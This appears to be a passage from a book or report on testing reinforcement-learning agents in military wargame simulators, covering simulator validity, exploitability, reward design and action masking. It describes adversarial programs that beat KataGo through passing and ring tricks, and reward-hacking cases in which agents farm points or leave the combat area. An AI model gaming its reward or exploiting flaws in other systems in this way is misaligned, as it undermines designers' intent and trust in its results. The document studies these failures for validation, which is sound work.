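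Simulators share errors when they have a common source. Two programs may use the same terrain map, which omits a river's steep banks, or take hit chances from the same firing trials. Programmers reuse code, and the same experts advise on several models. The connection is especially close in BAE's method, because the fast model is trained on the detailed simulator's output. When a plan succeeds in both, the result mainly shows that the fast model reproduces the detailed simulator accurately, since the two would also agree if the detailed simulator were wrong.

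Simulators with separate code are not necessarily independent. The Army Research Laboratory's two versions of Tiger Claw run on unrelated programs, OpSim and *StarCraft II*, but both follow a scenario designed by the same military experts. If those experts put Red's guns in an unlikely place, both programs will reward an attack on them. Two simulators that share most of their code can still provide a useful check on the northern route if they calculate detection differently and use separate terrain data. The value of the check depends on whether the simulators share the parts that the win relies on, which tracing the win has already identified.

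An analyst can also estimate r directly. Suppose earlier audits of the first simulator found 20 artefacts, including the dash across open ground, and the analyst runs all 20 in the second simulator. If 14 still work, r is about 70 per cent, although with so few cases the true figure could easily be 50 or 85. The analyst can make the matching estimate for real advantages by running strategies that have worked in real exercises.

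A third simulator adds little if it draws on the same sources as the first two. With r at 20 per cent and independent errors, a second agreement would raise the analyst's belief from 66 to about 90 per cent. With r at 70 per cent, the same calculation gives only 41 per cent, and even that is too high if the errors have one origin. For example, if all three simulators use a map that leaves out a river's banks, they will all repeat that error.

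### Fidelity and validity

SCEPTER's second stage relies on high-fidelity simulators, which represent the battle in great detail. This detail does not make them valid, because a detailed model can still be wrong. A crude model may also be accurate enough to be valid.

The argument for a more detailed simulator is that an agent's advantage often comes from something a simple model leaves out. Shorter turns remove the dash, and counting shells stops the artillery from firing forever. Engineers can also check the parts of a detailed model one at a time, such as the range of a radar or the speed of a tank on sand. Detailed models can also predict cases for which there are no records. For example, a model of how a crew sees and aims might predict how well it shoots in fog, which a table based on firing trials in clear weather can't do.

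But every added part needs its own data. Suppose a table of firing records gives the chance of a hit as 5 per cent, plus or minus one percentage point, or a fifth of that value. A more detailed program calculates the same chance by multiplying five quantities, such as the time taken to spot the target and the thickness of its armour, each also uncertain by a fifth. If those errors are independent, the result is uncertain by about 45 per cent (20 × √5), or more than two percentage points. The detailed program is then less accurate than the table wherever the table has data.

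A more detailed simulator also takes longer to run, so an analyst can test fewer variations of the assumptions in the same computing time. *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2021) describes a designed experiment that varied, among other things, the distance at which pilots fired and whether their aircraft carried a radar warning receiver. Each battle covered 12 minutes and ran at three times real time, and the whole set took about ten days. A model that ran 10,000 times faster than real time would finish each battle in less than a tenth of a second, so an analyst could test far more combinations and seeds.

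Sanchez suggests that if varying an input over its plausible range makes no noticeable difference to the result, a more elaborate model of that input is not worth building. Her example is a factory machine whose set-up time could be anywhere from 15 to 30 minutes without affecting the factory's output. The test needs repeating for each new strategy, though, because an input that never affected the old plans may determine whether the new one works. For example, the gun's performance at 2,200 metres did not affect any attack up the road until an agent stationed a platoon at that range.

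This is also a reason to be careful with the word "trusted". Pravia points out that people have spent decades refining some military simulators and that planners already find them useful. But much of that experience must come from the kinds of plan that staffs usually make, and a search for surprising plans is meant to find other kinds. More fidelity raises validity when it improves the part of the model that the strategy depends on and when good data support it. For the late decoy, data from a few hundred rounds fired at 2,200 metres would help more than an accurate model of every tree in the wood.

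## Wins that depend on the opponent

Testing premise 4, that a strategy's advantage holds against an opponent who adapts, requires an opponent who can look for a counter to the strategy. Firing more rounds at 2,200 metres would show how well the gun shoots at that range, but not whether Red's commander would let the crew keep shooting at the decoy.

### Best response, game value and exploitability

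A second invented battle shows how much the opponent can matter. Blue can attack by a northern or a southern route, and Red has enough troops to guard only one. The table gives Blue's chance of winning.

| | Red guards the north | Red guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| Blue attacks in the north | 30% | 90% |
| Blue attacks in the south | 70% | 20% |

Suppose the simulated Red is a script that always guards the south. An agent that trains against it learns to attack in the north and wins 90 per cent of the time. If Red hears of the plan and guards the north, the same attack wins 30 per cent of the time.

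Let x be Blue's plan, y Red's plan and v(x, y) Blue's chance of winning. A best response is the plan that does best against a given opposing plan. Blue's best response to y is the x that maximizes v(x, y), and Red's best response to x is the y that minimizes it. Attacking in the north is Blue's best response to the script, and guarding the north is Red's best response to that attack.

Either side can also choose at random, so that the other cannot predict it. If Blue goes north with probability p, it wins 70 − 40p per cent of battles when Red guards the north and 20 + 70p per cent when Red guards the south. These are equal when p is 5/11, and Blue then wins about 52 per cent whatever Red does. Red can hold Blue to the same 52 per cent by guarding the north seven times in eleven. Neither side can gain by changing its plan alone, which makes this pair of plans an equilibrium. Blue's result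 at equilibrium is the value of the game:

v* = max over x of min over y of v(x, y) = min over y of max over x of v(x, y).

A plan's exploitability is how far its result against the opponent's best response falls short of the game's value, v*. For Blue's plan x it is v* − min over y of v(x, y), and for Red's plan y it is max over x of v(x, y) − v*. Blue's plan of always attacking in the north has an exploitability of 22 points (52 − 30), and Red's plan of always guarding the south has an exploitability of 38 (90 − 52). *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the two sides' figures, which here gives (90 − 30)/2 = 30 points. The average is convenient because v* cancels out, and nobody can calculate v* in a large game.

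### Which number bears on a structural weakness

The 90 per cent measures how badly Red's present plan does against an attacker who knows it. Red can fix that by moving its guard, so the weakness is only in the plan. The 52 per cent figure reflects the limits of Red's force, because Red cannot be sure of holding Blue below it with the troops it has.

Whether 52 per cent is a weakness depends on what Red expected. If Red's staff expected to stop four attacks in five, they have learned that their force is much weaker than they thought, but if they expected an even fight, they have learned only that the guard should not always be in the south.

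Using the wrong figure can also distort a decision about buying more troops. With a second guard force, Red could cover both routes, and Blue's best option would be the northern route, with a 30 per cent chance of winning. The extra troops seem to cut Blue's chances by 60 points when the baseline is the scripted Red, but they cut them by 22 points when the baseline is a Red that already uses its existing troops well.

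Red's expectations also affect which plan Blue will meet. Red's commander may think a northern attack is unlikely because no army has ever used the northern track. If the commander puts the chance below 45 per cent, Red will guard the south. In that case, 90 per cent is a fair forecast of Blue's chance of winning with a surprise attack in the north, but only until Red's staff read the agent's results.

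The value of 52 per cent applies when neither side sees the other's choice in time to respond. If Blue's drones can show which route Red is guarding, Red does best to guard the north, and Blue wins 70 per cent of the time by going south. If Red can see Blue coming and shift its troops, Blue wins at most 30 per cent of the time. An analyst therefore has to decide what each side would know before calculating how a well-played battle would go.

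### The Red Force Response study

In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues at Frazer-Nash Consultancy report a figure similar to the 90 per cent in the example. They built their tool, Red Force Response, for a UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory project. It trains an agent to command Red so that a Blue commander can see how an enemy might respond to Blue's plan. In the main scenario, Blue's armour advances on two bridges, protected by fighters and six surface-to-air missile systems. Red has to destroy it, mainly from the air, before the armour captures the bridges.

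Chance and colleagues describe the Blue force as superior, but after 17,587 training episodes the Red agent won 91 per cent of 200 test battles. A plan written by a human user won 27 per cent. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the agent's win rate is about 86 to 95 per cent, so luck in the test battles does not explain the gap.

The conclusions that the 91 per cent supports depend on how Blue behaved. In the study's other scenario, a coastal defence that Red won 85 per cent of the time, Blue always made the same attack with two groups of tanks and a frigate. The paper is less explicit about Blue's behaviour in the air battle, but it gives Blue's units set tasks, such as capturing the bridges and destroying the ground station for Red's satellite, and mentions training a Blue agent only as future work. Like the enemy in the OpSim study, Blue therefore did not learn.

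The 91 per cent is evidence that Red has a strong counter to this Blue plan in this simulator, and that the human user had not found it. It does not estimate the value of the game or show that Blue's force is weak. Red may have succeeded partly because Blue was predictable. Red's fighters learned to gather in the south-west, where Blue's strike aircraft came to attack the ground station, and a Blue commander who knew this could try another approach.

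A fixed Blue still suits the tool's stated purpose, because a commander wants to know what could go wrong with a particular plan. Training and testing took about 16 hours, so the commander could revise the plan and train a new Red agent against it the next day. If Red still won about 90 per cent of the time against every revision, the results would begin to suggest a weakness in Blue's force.

### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

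The best evidence on how a strong player can fail against a particular opponent comes from Go, a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a program trained by self-play, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary program to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its moves but could not read the numbers inside it. The adversary started with a random network and played early versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

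In Go, players may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The first adversary exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo's network playing without look-ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was undecided, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

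A second attack on the repaired KataGo exposed a deeper fault. The new adversary places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. A person who had played for a few months might see the danger in time, but KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

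KataGo normally searches many possible continuations before each move. The table shows how the ring trick fared against KataGo with different amounts of search, and against other players.

| Player using the trick | Opponent | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | KataGo, 4,096 positions examined per move | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| Adversary | KataGo, 10 million positions per move | 72% of 50 |
| Adversary | Leela Zero, another superhuman program | 6.1% of 132 |
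| Adversary | ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program | 3.5% of 142 |
| Adversary | A human novice | None |
| Human expert | The top-ranked bot on a Go server, based on KataGo | 14 of 15 |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million positions take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

### Where the weakness lies

The adversary is a poor Go player. Wang and colleagues put it on a public server, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a beginner's rank. If the ring-trap were good Go, beginners would lose to it too. The trap therefore exploits a flaw in the programs that fall for it.

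The weakness also affects other Go programs with designs and training similar to KataGo's. The adversary had never trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, yet it beat each of them several times, which the best human players almost never do. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each examined 100,000 positions per move, and beat the server's top bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

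The adversary chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, but Leela Zero kept replying differently. Pelrine used the same strategy and adapted it to each opponent, so the strategy transferred much better than the adversary's policy. Testing only that policy would have made the fault look much narrower. A military agent's strategy may also transfer better than its policy.

An analyst can locate the weakness that the decoy exploits by testing it against Red commanders that different teams have programmed or trained. If the decoy works only against the original script, the flaw is in that script. If it works against every program but not against human officers, the programs share a flaw. The decoy is evidence of a weakness in Red's force only if it beats capable opponents who know it is coming and can use Red's troops as they like.

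### Attempts to repair KataGo

The obvious remedy is to retrain the losing agent. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of its games against the same version examining 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different form of the ring trick.

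Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo that had been trained on far more of these positions. One new adversary won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. That adversary won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move, although the trick worked less well when KataGo examined more positions.

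In each of nine further rounds, they also trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. This made KataGo harder to beat. The final version usually beat every earlier adversary, but the ninth adversary still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the final KataGo's computation, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096.

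Changing the type of network did not remove the fault either. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and its developer had suggested that such a network might misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adapted adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games. They now suspect that self-play causes the fault, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore positions it does not tend to create. This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it.

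In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. Defending against a known attack therefore takes relatively little computation, and success is little evidence that the defender can stop the next one. If Red's gun crew trains against the decoy until the decoy stops working, Red has removed one threat, but an analyst still has to search for others.

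### Populations of opponents

A learning agent can avoid depending on one opponent by training against a growing collection of them. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) observed that agents trained together can fit too closely to each other's behaviour. It proposed policy-space response oracles, a method that keeps a growing list of plans for each side. At every step, the method works out how each side should mix its plans, then uses RL to find each side a new plan that does well against the other's mixture.

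In the two-route battle, suppose Blue's list starts with attacking in the north and Red's with guarding the south. Blue wins 90 per cent of the time. Red adds its best response, guarding the north, and Blue's win rate drops to 30 per cent. Blue then adds the southern attack. Both lists are now complete, so neither side has anything left to add, and Blue wins 52 per cent of the time at the equilibrium between them.

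With exact best responses, the process always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-sided contest like this one, although it may have to list every possible plan first. RL finds only approximate best responses, so in a large simulation it may never find a plan that would change the result. Both Go teams suggest population methods as a possible defence, but Wang and colleagues warn that these methods need more computation than ordinary self-play. Researchers are still developing them, for example in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

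### Searching for a counter within a budget

An analyst who needs to check only one plan can use less computation by freezing the plan and training an opponent solely to beat it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. Timbers and colleagues explain that fixing one side turns the contest into an ordinary RL problem. They tested the method in games small enough for a computer to find the exact best response. In Leduc poker, a simplified card game, the trained opponents won between 86 and 99.6 per cent as much as the exact best responses did.

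Testing a plan against a strong general opponent is a poor substitute for training an opponent to exploit it. One Leduc poker agent lost 0.72 points a game to a much better player, but about 2.2 to an opponent trained to exploit it.

If the search finds a counter, the plan can be beaten in that simulator, but a counter may still exist if the search finds none. In a larger poker game, the learned opponent won only 69 per cent of what it could have won from a player who always calls, which is about the simplest opponent possible. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used either of their tricks before. The computation needed for an attack also varies greatly, so a search with enough to find one weakness can easily miss another. The passing trick took 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training computation, the ring trick took 14 per cent, and the ninth adversary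 in the arms race took 26 per cent of its opponent's.

A failed search for a counter is still some evidence that none exists. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a counter exists, and a 70 per cent chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search fails, the chance that one exists falls to about 23 per cent (0.15/0.65). The analyst can estimate the search's success rate by running it on plans with known counters, such as the early decoy.

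The amount of training needed to find a counter also suggests how likely a real enemy is to think of it. Timbers and colleagues point out that a chess player who always resigns and a strong one with a single fatal flaw are equally exploitable, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. But the second is much harder to learn to beat. A counter that Red's agent finds in 100 battles would probably occur to a staff officer, whereas one that takes a million battles may not occur to anyone before the attack.

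The result should therefore be reported with the conditions of the test, such as "no counter found in 100,000 battles by a Red agent that could move its guns but not add any". The restriction on Red matters because a defender can't use a counter that needs troops it doesn't have, so the weakness would remain.

### Games with hidden information

Go players can see the whole board, but a commander has to guess where the enemy is and what it intends. The board wargame *Stratego* is closer to a commander's situation. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a program, Ataraxos, by self-play for less than $8,000. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. The work has since appeared in *Nature*,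 according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

The conditions of the match make the result more convincing. Sokota and colleagues told Niemeijer that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, spread the 20 games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him extra for wins and draws. This gave him time and a reason to look for a trick that would work repeatedly. DeepMind's earlier program, DeepNash, won 42 of 50 online games in 2022, but its opponents did not know they were playing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won. This comparison comes from a rival team, but it shows how much a win rate can depend on what the opponents know.

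Twenty games against one person explore few of the possible ways to beat Ataraxos. KataGo also looked unbeatable by humans until a program trained specifically against it revealed the ring trick. The match is strong evidence that Ataraxos is skilled, but weaker evidence that it has no comparable flaw.

Another of the team's experiments shows the danger of planning against an inaccurate model of the enemy. Before each move, Ataraxos searches possible continuations, using its own network to play both sides. A penalty normally keeps the search from straying too far from the trained policy. When the team removed the penalty, Ataraxos's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it achieved without search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search had begun to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share. A military staff can make the same mistake if it tunes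 a plan too closely to its own model of the enemy.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar advance in Generals.io, the online game in which an earlier agent kept capturing castles while under attack. The new agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also finished first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public server, where many players could look for ways to beat it.

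These results suggest that hidden information no longer rules out training a strong opponent by self-play. Speed is a bigger obstacle for military simulators. Ataraxos learned from 163 million games, which would take about six years at the OpSim study's rate of 50 battles a minute. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Palma, Santos and Dias, 2025) tries to save time by training both sides on small maps before they play on larger ones. It reports promising results in typical scenarios, but its board wargames have much simpler rules than a military simulator.

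## The score the agent maximises and what real forces can do

A plan that works even when the opponent expects it can still be useless to a commander, because winning may involve losses the commander would not accept or actions that real troops cannot perform. Premise 5 is therefore that the score matches the commander's aims and that real forces could carry out the plan.

### What the score leaves out

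An agent gives no weight to anything outside its reward. Suppose Blue has 20 tanks and must take a bridge. The reward is 100 points for the bridge, minus 2 for every hour the attack lasts. In one plan, Blue shells the village beside the bridge and charges. This succeeds in 95 per cent of battles and takes three hours, but Blue loses 12 tanks. In the other plan, Blue crosses upstream at night. This succeeds in 85 per cent of battles and takes eight hours, and Blue loses 4 tanks.

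| What the reward counts | Charge | Night crossing |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge and the time taken | 89 | 69 |
| The same, minus 5 points for each tank lost | 29 | 49 |
| The bridge, the time taken and the next day's battle | 118 | 137 |

While tanks are free, the charge leads by 20 points. Any price above 2.5 points a tank reverses the ranking.

The last row shows how such a value for each tank could be calculated. The next day Blue has to attack a town, also worth 100 points. If it holds the bridge, it takes the town 80 per cent of the time with 16 tanks and 30 per cent with 8. The extra eight tanks therefore add 50 points to its expected score, or about 6 each. If the war ended at the bridge, tanks would be worth less and the charge might be the right plan, so nobody can set their value without knowing what the force has to do afterwards.

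This reward also does not penalise using up ammunition, harming villagers or violating borders. A commander might reject the charge because it uses three days' ammunition, because people live in the village, or because the guns would have to fire from a neutral country.

Adding the next day's battle to the reward does not help if the agent discounts later rewards too heavily. With one decision a minute, a battle 24 hours later is 1,440 steps away. At a discount factor of 0.99, the value Corbett used, the 100 points for that battle are worth about 0.00005 of a point now. The discount factor can also change an agent's tactics. In an experiment by Boron and Darken, cited by Goecks and colleagues, the discount factor determined which principles of war, such as massing forces, the agent followed.

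Rewards in published studies contain similar trade-offs. In the *StarCraft II* version of Tiger Claw, Blue earns as many points for crossing the wadi as it loses when a unit is destroyed. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Blue earns the crossing points for each unit, so a unit that crosses and is then destroyed leaves Blue's score unchanged. If it destroys one Red unit first, Blue gains 10 points overall. For the battle around Fort Irwin, the researchers left out the points for terrain because they wanted Blue to defend, in effect choosing between attack and defence before training began.

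A single total can also hide what a commander most wants to know. In the tests of *COA-GPT*, the language model's plans earned a higher average reward than the RL agents' plans, but Blue also suffered more casualties under them. OpSim can rank Blue's plans by ammunition, casualties, equipment losses and fuel. However, Goecks and colleagues trained their OpSim agent with a reward that covered only damage, destruction and distance from the goal, even though the agent could observe how much fuel and ammunition it had used. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises recording the real measures of a task separately from the training reward. In the bridge example, an analyst who did this would see the loss of 12 tanks as well as the score of 89 points.

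### Points without a battle

The bridge reward omits the downsides of the agent's actions. Other rewards give credit for behaviour that has little to do with the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward as one where increasing the reward can lead to less of what the designer wants. The textbook adds that most practical rewards are hackable to some degree. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), a case study on a mobile robot, warns that agents may "farm" intermediate rewards or end an episode early to collect the final one.

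Corbett's squad may have been farming points. Across the five settings Corbett tried, the three highest average scores, up to 8.66, all came from squads that killed nobody. The only squad that killed anyone averaged 2.04. Its scores are not exactly comparable with the others, because Corbett had removed some of the points for kills and losses, but anyone choosing a squad by score would have picked one that killed nobody.

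Corbett's reward also lets a squad gain points by pacing back and forth. The squad loses 0.0008 points for a step away from the enemy, less than half of what it gains for a step closer. Over 5,000 steps, pacing would gain it 3 points, more than the 2.7 it would get for killing six soldiers. Corbett does not report such pacing, and making the penalty for a retreat equal to the reward for an advance would remove the incentive.

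Dharna and colleagues describe two cases from small *StarCraft II* battles that Samvelyan and colleagues built in 2019 to study teamwork between agents. Some agents exploited the way shields regenerate to collect more reward. Others left the combat area, and the game's own program then took over their units and fought for them. Correcting the reward values would stop the first exploit. The second also depends on how the game handles units outside the area, so an analyst who had already audited the simulator might have found it then.

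### What happens when the objective changes

Analysts can test how much a strategy depends on the score by changing the score and checking whether the agent still uses the strategy. *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass et al., 2023) describes an agent that makes this easy. Researchers from Airbus Defence and Space and the German armed forces trained it in ReLeGSim, their simulator of battles between battalions, on several objectives, each written in words and linked to its own reward. The same policy moved its companies differently when the user asked for the fastest possible attack than when the user asked for the fewest possible losses.

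If a flanking route appears under both objectives, it probably owes more to Red's position and the terrain than to the weights in one objective. If it appears only when speed matters most, the finding applies only to a commander who prioritises speed. Training on three objectives was slower at first than training on one but later produced a higher win rate, which Möbius and colleagues attribute to wider exploration.

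A small experiment with language models also suggests that objectives matter, although these models respond to written instructions and were not trained to maximise a score in the game. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had the models play two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. In two versions, the players set their own aims and avoided war. In a third, one state had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne, whose players chose from a menu of moves, had found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulations. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves, so they say they cannot tell whether the objective explains the difference from Payne's result.

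### The ReLeGSim study

Two years later the German team used ReLeGSim to look for weak points in plans written by people. In *Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025), a user draws an operational plan on a map, with an arrow for each company's route and settings such as a left or right flanking attack. An RL agent then carries out that plan for one side. At each step, it picks a company, decides whether the company should move, take up a position, observe, call for fire or do nothing, and then chooses the place or target. The agent has to fight as well as it can within the plan, so that a defeat can be attributed to the plan.

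The opposing side strictly follows its own plan, so a success is no evidence that the agent's strategy would work against an enemy who adapts. A defeat is still informative, because the strategy failed against an enemy who could not respond to it.

The team's main difficulty was getting the agent to obey orders. Under the first reward, the agent gained a little for each step towards the target, lost a little for each step away, and received a large bonus for capturing the target in time, adjusted for the number of surviving units. Nothing in this reward encouraged it to follow the arrows, so the team added points for staying near the assigned route and penalties for leaving it. The reward eventually exceeded 200 lines of code and became hard to understand, and some of its goals conflicted, such as avoiding losses and pressing the attack.

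These penalties failed to keep the agent to the plan, so the team blocked every action that did not fit it, a technique called action masking. A company on an assigned route could no longer choose a move that would take it off the route. The team could then go back to rewarding the agent for the mission, and the agent became more predictable. Möbius and colleagues say that masking clearly worked better, but they give no win rates or violation counts comparing the two methods.

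Training ran through 14 levels, numbered 0 to 13. At level 0, a single attacking unit faced no defenders, and the later levels had up to seven units on each side. Reaching the last level took 12 days on one graphics card and 60 processors.

To compare plans, the team used data farming and recorded how often each plan succeeded, how long it took and how many units it lost. They also produced heatmaps showing how much movement or fighting took place in each part of the map. If a plan's losses cluster at one crossroads, the planner knows where to change the route or add artillery support.

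The team also used heatmaps earlier, to draft plans for testing. It trained an agent with no plan and mapped the routes the agent preferred. This is a sensible source of ideas, but if the agent favoured a route because of an error in the terrain data, a plan based on that route would benefit from the same error.

A poor result can also come from either a weak plan or an agent that carries it out badly. Testing the plan with several agents from separate training runs would help to distinguish the two causes. If all the agents lose at the same crossroads, the plan is the more likely cause.

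Möbius and colleagues write that their analysis makes plans robust and effective in real-world scenarios, but they report no comparison with an exercise, a past battle or another simulator's results. They acknowledge that such systems need verification and validation, and they leave to future work whether the trained policies transfer to new situations. The study is good evidence that a planner can make an agent follow a drawn plan and see where it fails in ReLeGSim, but it provides no evidence that a real battalion would fail in the same places.

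### Penalties and masks

An agent will take a penalised action if the action earns more points than the penalty deducts. If leaving the route loses 3 points and a short cut gains 5, the agent learns to leave the route. The designer can raise the penalty to 50, but the agent may then become so cautious that it never attacks.

A mask acts directly on the policy by changing the preferences that determine each action's probability. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) explains that the program replaces a forbidden action's preference with a very large negative number, so its probability becomes practically zero. If the three actions in the battle for the hill start at one third each and a mask forbids the road, the other two rise to one half. The agent doesn't have to try the road to learn that it is forbidden, and no reward can lead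 it to take the road.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compared masking invalid actions with penalising them as the number of invalid actions grew. Masking continued to work well, while agents that were only penalised sometimes struggled to earn even their first reward. Agents trained with a mask still behaved usefully after the researchers removed it.

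Penalties can work if the designer introduces them late. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents controlling simulated robots first learned the basic task, then trained on a reward that included the constraint. They learned to balance the two and did much better than agents trained on the full reward from the start. We don't know whether this would have fixed the 200-line reward, since combat involves more conflicting aims than most robot tasks.

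Action masks suit rules that no gain would justify breaking, such as a ban on shelling a hospital. Losses and ammunition are better left in the reward, because a commander trades them off against other things.

### Doctrine during the search or after it

The 2020 masking study blocked only invalid actions, so its agents lost no useful options. A mask that enforces a plan or a doctrine also blocks actions that would work. Möbius and colleagues concede that it can stop an agent from leaving its route briefly to avoid a threat or seize an opportunity, as a real company commander might. Their test can therefore make a plan look weaker than it would be if good officers carried it out. If the purpose is to discover new strategies, a rule taken from the manual may block them along with the absurd ones.

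An earlier experiment by the same team measured part of this trade-off. Möbius, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Interleaved Online Behavior Cloning for Complex Reinforcement Learning Applications*, added a term to the training objective that drew the agent towards the actions of a scripted commander following military tactics:

J = J(reward) + β × J(imitation).

The number β sets the strength of the guidance, which fell to zero during training. The script guided only the first 3 of 12 levels, and its flanking attack won 45 per cent of its battles. Even so, the guided agent reached the highest level in about a third of the steps that an unguided agent needed, and it won more often in the later, unguided levels.

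Too much guidance hurt the agent's results. The agent learned faster at first with β at 4 than with β at 1, but its final win rate was lower. Fading the guidance out over 300 million steps gave worse results than fading it out over 100 million. Möbius and colleagues explain that strong guidance left the agent less room to explore. The comparison seems to rest on one training run per setting. It also measured win rates, so it does not show whether the less guided agents found plans that the others missed.

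There are good reasons to impose rules during the search rather than filter out forbidden plans afterwards. An unconstrained agent may spend all its training perfecting a plan that nobody would carry out. If each training run has a 90 per cent chance of settling on a forbidden plan, there is about a 12 per cent chance that all of 20 independent runs will do so, leaving nothing after filtering. A filter also cannot repair a plan. Deleting the artillery fire from the charge on the bridge leaves tanks driving at undamaged guns, whereas an agent trained without artillery would have looked for another way across.

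The reason to filter plans afterwards is that people can learn from the rejected ones, whereas a mask leaves no record of the plans it prevented. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra and Kanhai, 2026) shows one form a filter can take. Its small benchmark scores each finished plan for quality and, separately, for how well it fits a rough checklist inspired by the US Army's operations manual. A planner could look first at plans that score high on quality and low on fit with doctrine, since any discovery is likely to be among them. But the benchmark uses synthetic data and an invented quality score, so it does not show that the checklist picks out good plans.

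Which approach is better depends on the rule. Physical limits and the law of war belong in the search, because Blue cannot use a plan that breaks them. Habits and doctrine are better applied afterwards, or in a second search whose results an analyst can compare with the first. If the best plan scores 70 with a rule and 85 without it, the rule lowers the best score by 15 points, and the army can decide whether to keep it. An agent that plays the enemy should have the enemy's limits, because a Red agent restricted to Blue's doctrine will miss the attacks that Blue's staff have also failed to consider.

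### Whether real forces could carry it out

A simulated unit receives an order instantly, understands it perfectly and starts at once. An analyst can test whether a plan depends on this by adding realistic delays and misunderstandings to the simulator and running the plan again.

| Limit | What to check | How to impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Would the commander have every fact the agent uses, as early and as exactly? | Remove or delay the observation, or add errors of a realistic size |
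| Communication | How long do orders and reports take, and how many never arrive? | Hold back each message and drop some at random |
| Reaction time | How long does a staff need to notice a change and decide? | Let the agent decide only every 30 minutes, for example |
| Training | Have these troops practised the manoeuvre, at night if necessary? | Use speeds and delays from exercise records |
| Supply | Are there enough shells, fuel and repair crews? | Count them, and stop units that run out |
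| Law and rules of engagement | May these troops attack this target by this means? | Mask the forbidden actions |

The first reruns should follow the plan as written orders, using the same seeds as before and applying one limit at a time. If the plan fails under a limit, retraining the agent under that limit shows whether the idea can still work in another form. The final run should apply all the limits together.

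The late decoy on the hill shows why, because the first platoon has to appear on turn 10, just before the second leaves the wood on turn 11. If the order to appear takes two turns to arrive, the decoy shows itself on turn 12, after the gun has destroyed the second platoon, and Blue scores −6.0 at best instead of 7.7. Sending the order two turns earlier solves the problem if the delay is always two turns. If the delay varies evenly between zero and two turns, the decoy sometimes appears too soon and the gun gets extra shots at it. Blue's average score is then 6.9, still well above the 4.6 for sending both platoons through the wood. But if the gun's chance of a hit is also 12 per cent a turn instead of 5, the average drops to 4.5 and the simpler plan is slightly better.

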